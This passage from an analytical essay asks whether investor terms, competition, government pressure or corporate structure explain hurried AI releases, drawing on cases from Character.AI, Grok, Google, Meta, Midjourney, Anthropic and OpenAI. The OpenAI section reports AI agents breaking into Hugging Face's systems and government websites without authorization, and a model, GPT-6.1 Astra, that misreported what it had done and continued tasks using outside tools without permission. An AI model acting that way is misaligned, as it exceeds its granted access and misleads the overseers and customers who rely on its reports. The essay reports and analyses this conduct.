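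In late 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. Lawsuits and government pressure explain the timing better than the reported earlier exit of venture investors who might have pushed for growth. The FTC had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, and two senators introduced a bill to ban them for minors the day before Character.AI announced its decision. The company said minors made up less than 10% of its users, which limited the business it stood to lose.

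Before any venture investor was involved, Shazeer and De Freitas already wanted to launch a chatbot. Google could block the launch, while Andreessen Horowitz had strong reasons to support it. Venture capital seems to have mattered here mainly because it funded a decision the founders had already made.

### Grok's image tools

xAI, Musk's AI company, added a "spicy" mode to the image and video generator in its chatbot Grok in August 2025. Within days, a journalist at The Verge found that it would make a topless video of Taylor Swift even though the journalist had not asked for nudity. xAI therefore had a public warning months before late December, when X, the social network it owned, let users edit other people's posted photographs with Grok.

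Users soon asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026. Britain's communications regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations. X first limited its image tools to paying users, and a few days later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

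xAI could restrict Grok in about three weeks because it was a hosted service. No one could restrict Stable Diffusion 1.5 in this way. The restrictions did little to help people victimized during those three weeks, since others could save and share the images.

xAI announced a $20 billion funding round on January 6, in the middle of the scandal, having aimed for $15 billion. The investors had probably agreed to the deal earlier, so the round does not show that they approved of the feature, and it is hard to see why they would have needed it. Musk's own views are a better explanation. CNN reported that he had complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image generator, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left in the weeks before the scandal.

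### Rivals without venture investors

Google and Meta also launched AI products hastily, though neither depends on venture capital, which suggests that such funding is not the main cause. Google was more careful at first. In December 2022, Jeff Dean, its head of AI, told staff that Google had to move more conservatively than a startup because people trusted its answers and it had more reputation to lose. Three months later, it opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public.

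Bloomberg reported that Google employees who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that Jen Gennai, who led the company's work on responsible AI, had overruled a risk assessment by members of her team who thought Bard wasn't ready. Gennai said she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who decided on a limited experimental launch. In both accounts, Google launched Bard after its own reviewers had objected. The company had enough cash to wait for years, and the obvious reason for launching when it did was rivalry with OpenAI and Microsoft.

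A company without venture investors can still face pressure from shareholders. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day in February 2023, after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard making a factual mistake. Shareholders seem to have punished the company both for being behind in AI and for being careless.

Meta is a clearer case, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and shareholders cannot remove him. In November 2022 Meta withdrew a public demonstration of Galactica, a model meant to help scientists, after three days in which users got it to write convincing nonsense. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages. Reuters also reported that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too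 cautious with the chatbots and making them boring with safety restrictions. This resembles the case of Character.AI, although Meta has no venture investors.

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has never taken venture capital. When it opened to the public in July 2022, it had no funding round to prepare for and no investors' return target to meet. Its founder, David Holz, said within weeks that it was already profitable.

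Midjourney's safeguards were weak. In early 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate asked four image generators for misleading pictures about elections, and Midjourney produced them in 65% of the tests, more often than the generators from OpenAI, Microsoft and Stability AI. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in 2025, alleging that it had copied their characters and ignored their requests to adopt protections that other services already used. Midjourney did give up some growth when it ended free trials in March 2023, citing abuse and heavy demand, and it blocked images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the 2024 election.

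These three companies show that a developer without venture investors can still release a product with weak safeguards, but they do not show whether venture investors make such releases more common.

### Claude and Mythos

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the spring of 2022, well before ChatGPT appeared. In March 2023, it said it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of launching it because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. By then it was releasing Claude, saying the model was no longer so far ahead of what the public already had.

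As in the earlier example, Anthropic could take its time over a launch because it had raised money first. It had raised $580 million that April, mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent donor to work on AI risks. But many well-funded startups launch as soon as they can, so it is the founders' beliefs that explain why Anthropic chose to wait.

The restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 is harder to interpret, because Anthropic gave up less by waiting. The partners that got the model were to use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. These partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Anthropic's most important corporate investors still had access. Very large models are also expensive to run, and a company that is short of chips loses less revenue by limiting access to one.

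Even so, concern about misuse is the most convincing main reason for holding Mythos back. The people it might have harmed were mostly victims of future cyberattacks. They were not paying Anthropic, so a company that cared only about sales would have had less reason to protect them.

### OpenAI's slowdown in 2026

Government action is the clearest explanation for one delay at OpenAI. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve each customer's access. OpenAI initially limited the release.

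Later that summer, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rules then required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

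OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the newest models it meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. If the monitoring system flags a likely serious breach and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity.

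OpenAI's written rules evidently had some effect, but they leave its managers a lot of freedom. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Political pressure was also rising. TechSpot pointed out that the August announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action against companies that did not slow down.

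OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after the first warning, and two more models later that month. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

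Several factors may explain the decision. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after admitting that its agents had entered government websites without authorization (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). The company was also short of computing power, and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month subscription because Astra was so popular (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). A company that cannot serve everyone who wants its current model loses less by holding back the next. OpenAI had also been releasing models quickly, so customers already had new ones to use (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

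Most of these pressures also applied to OpenAI's other September models, which it released. GPT-6.1 Astra differed in its test results, so those results best explain why OpenAI dropped it. The faults would have directly hurt paying customers, since businesses do not want software that misreports its work or goes beyond its instructions. Political pressure may have raised the standard the model had to meet.

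The delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and said the same month, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. None of its disclosed financing terms penalized a delay of a few weeks, and it had recently raised plenty of money. A startup with six months of cash could find it much harder to abandon a model with the same test results.

OpenAI attributes its hurry to competition. It argues that a developer that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals, and it wants all the leading developers to accept common limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In September Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with staff, on the condition that rivals joined in. Amodei has gone further and asked for laws that would act as speed limits, according to Faridi's *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend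 Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both have a motive to blame rivals rather than the shareholders whose money they need. Still, their proposals make sense mainly if competition really makes it hard to wait, because a company pushed only by its investors would gain little from slowing its competitors.

### Whether safety sells

Safety sometimes makes an AI company more valuable, which gives investors less reason to favor risky releases. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about fares. The sum was small, but a business that is liable for its chatbot's mistakes has reason to pay more for a reliable one.

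Suppose a startup called Kestrel sells its model to businesses, and two more months of testing would cost it $15 million in sales. Without the tests, there is a 20% chance of errors that drive away customers worth $100 million, an expected loss of $20 million. Kestrel should finish the tests even if it cares only about profit. Now suppose instead that the likely fault would help strangers commit fraud, and the chance of losing those customers is only 2%. The expected loss falls to $2 million, so Kestrel would gain an expected $13 million by launching immediately.

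Customers therefore pay for some kinds of safety and not others. The dishonesty that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra would have harmed the model's users, while Mythos mainly endangered people who had never used it. Customer demand worked even more strongly against safety in Grok's image tools, because some customers wanted the feature that harmed other people, and X briefly limited that feature to paying users.

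Anthropic has presented itself as the careful choice for businesses and has grown very quickly, but this growth does not prove that customers were paying for safety. Many of them probably wanted Claude because it is unusually good at writing software. A better test would be to compare two models of similar ability and price, one with stronger safeguards, and see which one businesses chose.

Refusing a customer's request on safety grounds can cost a company money. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals court upheld the label in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns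 investors in its prospectus that the dispute may lead other customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra contract protections. But the refusal also seems to have attracted some customers, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart within days of the president's announcement.

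## What happened where the usual investor terms were changed

If investors' terms push AI companies toward risky releases, companies that change those terms should release their models more carefully. OpenAI limited what its investors could earn, and both OpenAI and Anthropic let people with no financial stake choose most of their directors. Both companies had founders who worried about AI from the start, so a careful release might be due to the founders' beliefs rather than the new terms. A hasty release is more informative, because the new terms failed to prevent it.

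### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledged donations. In March 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise the billions it needed for computing power. Weiss describes the structure in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, most of its directors held no stake in it, and all of them had a legal duty to put the mission first. Investors and employees shared the profits up to a cap, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could earn at most $1 billion. Later caps were reportedly lower, and Microsoft's was rumored to be 20 times its first $1 billion.

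A low enough cap on investors' returns can remove a fund manager's reason to prefer long shots. In the earlier example, carried interest led a manager to favor a 6% chance of a $90 billion sale over a 30% chance of a $20 billion one. If returns were capped at three times the investment, the long shot would pay the manager an average of $360,000 instead of $3.6 million, while the likelier sale would still pay an average of $1.2 million. Any cap below about 5.3 times the investment would reverse the manager's preference, but a cap of 100 times would not affect it.

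OpenAI was not consistently more cautious when its structure limited investors more. It initially withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019, when it was still purely a nonprofit. Under the nonprofit's control and with caps on investors' returns, it launched ChatGPT without telling its board and reportedly squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, after it had apparently removed the caps. By then its models were far more dangerous and the government was paying attention, so this does not show that removing the caps made OpenAI more careful. But the caps and the nonprofit's control were clearly not enough to prevent hurried launches.

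### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Fan and Nguyen cite reports that, by the next day, pressure from investors and employees had led the board to seek his return. On November 20, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Investors reportedly considered writing off their stakes entirely. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

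The employees had money at stake too. According to press reports at the time, they had been about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. They may also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board had barely explained its decision.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review found a breakdown in trust. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the dismissal, so the dispute was apparently not about a particular release. But a board that tried to stop a launch against the wishes of its staff and its main supplier of computing power could face the same threat.

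### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation and giving the nonprofit a large stake instead of full control. Investors had made some of their money conditional on a restructuring. After public criticism and talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025 so that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring that October, and neither attorney general objected.

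The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company. Investors hold ordinary stock that rises in value with the company. That suggests the caps on their returns are gone, although Weiss notes that critics complained OpenAI had not disclosed the details.

OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general that directly affect releases. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even if the company's risk rules allow it. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' returns. The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, but most of the nonprofit's other directors do, so the two boards are not very independent of each other.

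### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic relies on its status as a public benefit corporation and on a trust run by outsiders, rather than on a cap on its investors' returns, which it has never had. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

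Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could at first elect one of the company's five directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), this number would rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Each funding round at an ordinary startup tends to give investors more board seats, but at Anthropic raising money could give the trust more.

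Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, with a second layer of control. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters other than the trust's directors. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, that share follows the public shareholders' vote if the founders cannot agree. The arrangement ends once the number of founders remaining in the company has been below three for 90 days.

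This protects the founders from shareholders who want faster launches, but the founders are shareholders themselves. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth $17 billion to $19 billion at the $70 to $78 price range Anthropic set before the listing. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave each with more than $3 billion at those prices.

Accounts differ on whether the trust can block a release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that it can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), finds that Anthropic must give the trust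 advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust therefore seems able to stop a launch mainly by choosing directors who will stop it, or by replacing those who won't.

Even that power was weaker shortly before the listing. In early October the board had seven seats, four of them for the trust's directors, but one of those four was vacant. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken a three-to-three tie, so the trust's three directors could not have stopped a launch that the other three wanted, although the trust could have filled the vacancy.

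The trust may not be permanent. According to Weiss, a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. In October, loops noted that the trust agreement, which presumably explains how this could be done, was not public.

| Company | Who chooses most directors | Who can stop a release | What investors can do about a delay |
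|---|---|---|---|
| A typical startup such as Kestrel | Founders and investors | Managers or the board | Press their directors, or refuse the next round |
| OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 | The nonprofit's board | Managers or the nonprofit's board | Withhold money or computing power |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The nonprofit's board | Managers, either board, or the nonprofit's safety committee | Sell shares, or withhold new money or computing power |
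| Anthropic since its listing | The trust | Managers or the board | Sell shares, or withhold new money or computing power |

A board can also order a release that managers oppose, but investors in OpenAI and Anthropic cannot force one through the board because they do not choose most of the directors. Their influence depends on how much each company needs what they supply.

### Weiss's case against altered structures

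Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, thinks that this informal influence often outweighs formal control. Investors who supply money in stages can demand an early launch before providing the next round. A cloud company can make the same demand before supplying more computing power, and a star founder can threaten to leave. Even directors who care only about the public may give in, because the company can't release anything useful if it closes.

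In Weiss's example, such directors control a startup that is nearly out of cash. A safety feature would add 10 to the product's value to society but make it slightly less profitable. The investor threatens to close the startup unless it launches the product immediately without the feature.

| Value to society without the feature | Value with it | What the directors would do if free to choose | What they do under the threat | Loss to society |
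|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing | Release nothing | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | Let the startup close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without it | 10 |

The threat does the most damage when the unsafe product is still better than no product. Only directors who refused every avoidable risk would always resist it, but Weiss thinks such directors would harm society by blocking useful products.

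The example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat. Suppose the investor would earn $30 million from an immediate launch and $25 million from a later, safer one. Closing the startup would earn the investor nothing, so the directors could reasonably ignore the threat. The threat is more believable if the investor has a better alternative, as Microsoft did in 2023, when it could have hired OpenAI's staff.

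Outside directors may also misjudge the risk. Weiss distinguishes harm caused by conflicts of interest from harm caused by incompetence. Independent directors reduce the first, but they usually know less about the technology than the founders, so they may block a safe product because they wrongly suspect the founders of bias. Knowing less matters most when a danger is technically hard to assess, such as whether an AI system that controls missiles could escape human control. If the danger is social, such as a music recommender that narrows people's tastes, outsiders may judge it at least as well as the founders.

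### Why a cap may not work

Capping returns matters little to an investor who profits in other ways. The cap on Microsoft's returns from its OpenAI shares, for example, did not limit what it could earn by selling computing power or using OpenAI's models in its own products. In data Weiss cites for most of 2023, deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI startups. Many of these investors want customers for their cloud services or early access to technology. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones.

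When a cap affects investors, it may lead them to reject useful safety work. Suppose a company expects to sell for $100 million, and two shareholders own half each. A safety feature is equally likely to raise the price to $120 million by preventing lawsuits or lower it to $90 million because of its cost. An uncapped shareholder gains $2.5 million on average. A shareholder whose payout is capped at $50 million gets either $50 million or $45 million, losing $2.5 million on average. If either can veto the feature, the capped shareholder may block it. A cap of $500 million would have no effect, and a cap of $5 million would leave the shareholder financially indifferent to the feature.

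The capped shareholder would have the same reason to object to a reckless product with the same possible sale prices. The cap therefore discourages financial gambles in general, and whether that protects the public depends on which gambles the company is considering.

### What an altered structure costs

Unusual structures can also make it harder to raise money. Investors may pay less per share if outsiders control the company, and employees may prefer a rival's uncapped shares. Weiss cites a study that found only 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations from 2013 to 2019, when venture funds made about 50,000 investments overall.

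OpenAI and Anthropic could ask for unusual terms because investors were eager to back them. Anthropic's first two large rounds, of $124 million and $580 million, were about 11 and 25 times the median for their stage. An ordinary founder who asks for the same terms may not find an investor. Weiss therefore calls these structures fragile, though not inherently flawed, and opposes making them a standard for all AI startups.

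### The defense of OpenAI's original structure

*Not for Private Gain*, an open letter of April 2025, asked the two attorneys general to block OpenAI's restructuring. Its signatories included AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates. They wrote before Weiss's article appeared, but their letter and its two follow-ups answer much of it.

They wanted the nonprofit to keep full management control, including the power to fire the company's executives. Without it, they argued, even a controlling shareholder could replace directors but not overrule them on a particular decision. They also wanted most directors to be independent. Weiss agrees that an independent majority reduces conflicts of interest but points out that it doesn't address money, computing power or expertise.

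Their best argument is about enforcement. An attorney general can take a nonprofit to court for abandoning its mission, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to the public. The letter's drafters called that duty "toothless in practice", and Weiss knows of no such suit in Delaware. Weiss replies that a company can give safety-minded shareholders vetoes by contract, and cites scholars who think attorneys general rarely enforce nonprofits' duties.

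The events of 2025 support the letter on this point. The attorneys general had authority over the restructuring because OpenAI was a nonprofit. OpenAI left the nonprofit in control after talking to them, and they also secured the safety committee's power to halt releases. An ordinary startup would not have needed their approval. The nonprofit structure did little to slow launches while it was in place, but it gave public officials leverage when OpenAI wanted to change it.

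xAI had no such obstacle. It began as a Nevada benefit corporation, and CNBC reported in 2025 that it had quietly dropped that status by May 2024.

### Whom directors must protect

Weiss doubts that careful directors need a special legal form to protect them. Most American startups are Delaware corporations, whose directors owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Directors may still spend money on safety if they believe it will benefit shareholders in the long run, for example by preventing lawsuits. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess informed directors who have no conflict of interest. The rule would therefore usually protect Kestrel's directors from losing a lawsuit, whether they delayed a launch for four months of testing or launched without the tests.

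In the *Trados* case, a Delaware court considered directors' duties to different shareholders. Trados, a translation software company, agreed in 2005 to sell itself for $60 million. Its preferred investors had a liquidation preference of $57.9 million. A bonus plan paid managers $7.8 million for completing a sale, the preferred investors received the other $52.2 million, and common shareholders got nothing. Without the bonus plan, common shareholders would have received $2.1 million.

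One of the common shareholders sued. The directors had to prove that the sale was fair because most of them had conflicts of interest. In 2013 the court found that they had ignored the common shareholders' interests, but they won because the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale. Trados was unlikely to grow fast enough for its value to exceed the preferred investors' claim, which increased each year.

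According to the court, directors should generally put common shareholders first once they have honored the preferred investors' contract rights. Suppose Kestrel could either sell for $61 million, leaving its common shareholders with nothing, or launch a half-tested product that might make it worth far more. The reasoning in *Trados* gives the directors grounds to consider the launch for the common shareholders' sake, but no separate duty to the people the product might harm.

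Broughman and Wansley give further reasons to expect little from corporate law. Venture investors hardly ever sue founders, because they would lose future deals if they became known for it. In Broughman and Wansley's model, investors also want the founder to take risks, so they have no reason to complain about a gamble they encouraged. Members of the public who are harmed have a reason to sue, but they cannot bring shareholder lawsuits against directors.

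Delaware requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor their company's most important risks. In 2019 its supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board allegedly had no committee or regular procedure for overseeing food safety. Directors of AI companies could face similar claims. But any damages would go to the company, not to the victims, and directors who set up a monitoring system and then take a known risk are much harder to sue.

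### A mandatory safety committee

Fan and Nguyen want to amend corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on their boards. If that committee had to review test results before every major release, it would at least know what it was approving. The unusual structures did not ensure this. OpenAI's directors could not question ChatGPT's launch beforehand because nobody had told them about it.

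If investors and founders chose a committee's members, and those members owed their loyalty to shareholders, the committee would have little reason to stop a profitable release that endangered only outsiders. It would need a duty to the public and the power to block a release. OpenAI's current committee has both, but most of OpenAI's releases happened before the committee had that power, so there is little evidence of how often it will use it. Even a strong committee would face the pressures that Weiss describes if the company were about to run out of cash.

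The rule could also be easy to avoid. American corporate law is mostly state law, so a company could incorporate in a state without the requirement, unless every state or Congress adopted it. A tiny startup may not have enough independent directors to form a useful committee, so it would make more sense to apply the rule only to companies whose models are capable enough to cause serious harm.

### Making companies pay for harm

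Liability addresses the problem more directly, because a company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, regardless of its contracts with investors. It also applies to companies such as Google, Meta and Midjourney, whose releases have nothing to do with venture capital.

It works poorly when the harm exceeds the company's assets. In the earlier example, the risky strategy could cause a $1.8 billion accident, which made the expected harm $18 million. The company would expect to pay only about $500,000 of that, even if victims could take everything it owned.

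Compulsory insurance could close that gap. Suppose the company must buy full coverage before it pursues the risky strategy, and its investors put up another $18 million for the premium. If their liquidation preference rises from $20 million to $38 million and they still own 40%, they collect $24.5 million on average, or $6.5 million after subtracting the premium. The cautious strategy would earn them $20.5 million. Without insurance, the investors were nearly indifferent between the two strategies, but now they would have good reason to refuse the risky one, even though the founder would still prefer it.

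An insurer would need to estimate the risk and pay the claim, which may be impossible for a catastrophe, as Anthropic has warned its investors. Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution: courts could add punitive damages when a smaller accident came close to being a catastrophe. If a company could expect 100 minor accidents for every $1.8 billion disaster, adding $18 million to the damages for each minor accident would make it pay for the full risk. This works only if the minor accidents usually come first and the company can afford the damages.

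Investors can also be paid before anyone sues, as Character.AI's were before the first family did. Making shareholders personally liable in proportion to their stakes, as the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1991, would give them a reason to ask about safety before they invest. But the law would have to cover investors who had already sold their shares, and many funds might avoid even careful AI startups.

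Liability is hardest to enforce when a model's weights are open. When someone uses a downloaded model to produce illegal images or attack a network, victims may never learn which model it was, let alone prove that its developer was at fault. A startup that publishes dangerous weights may therefore pay nothing for the harm they cause, however strict the law is.
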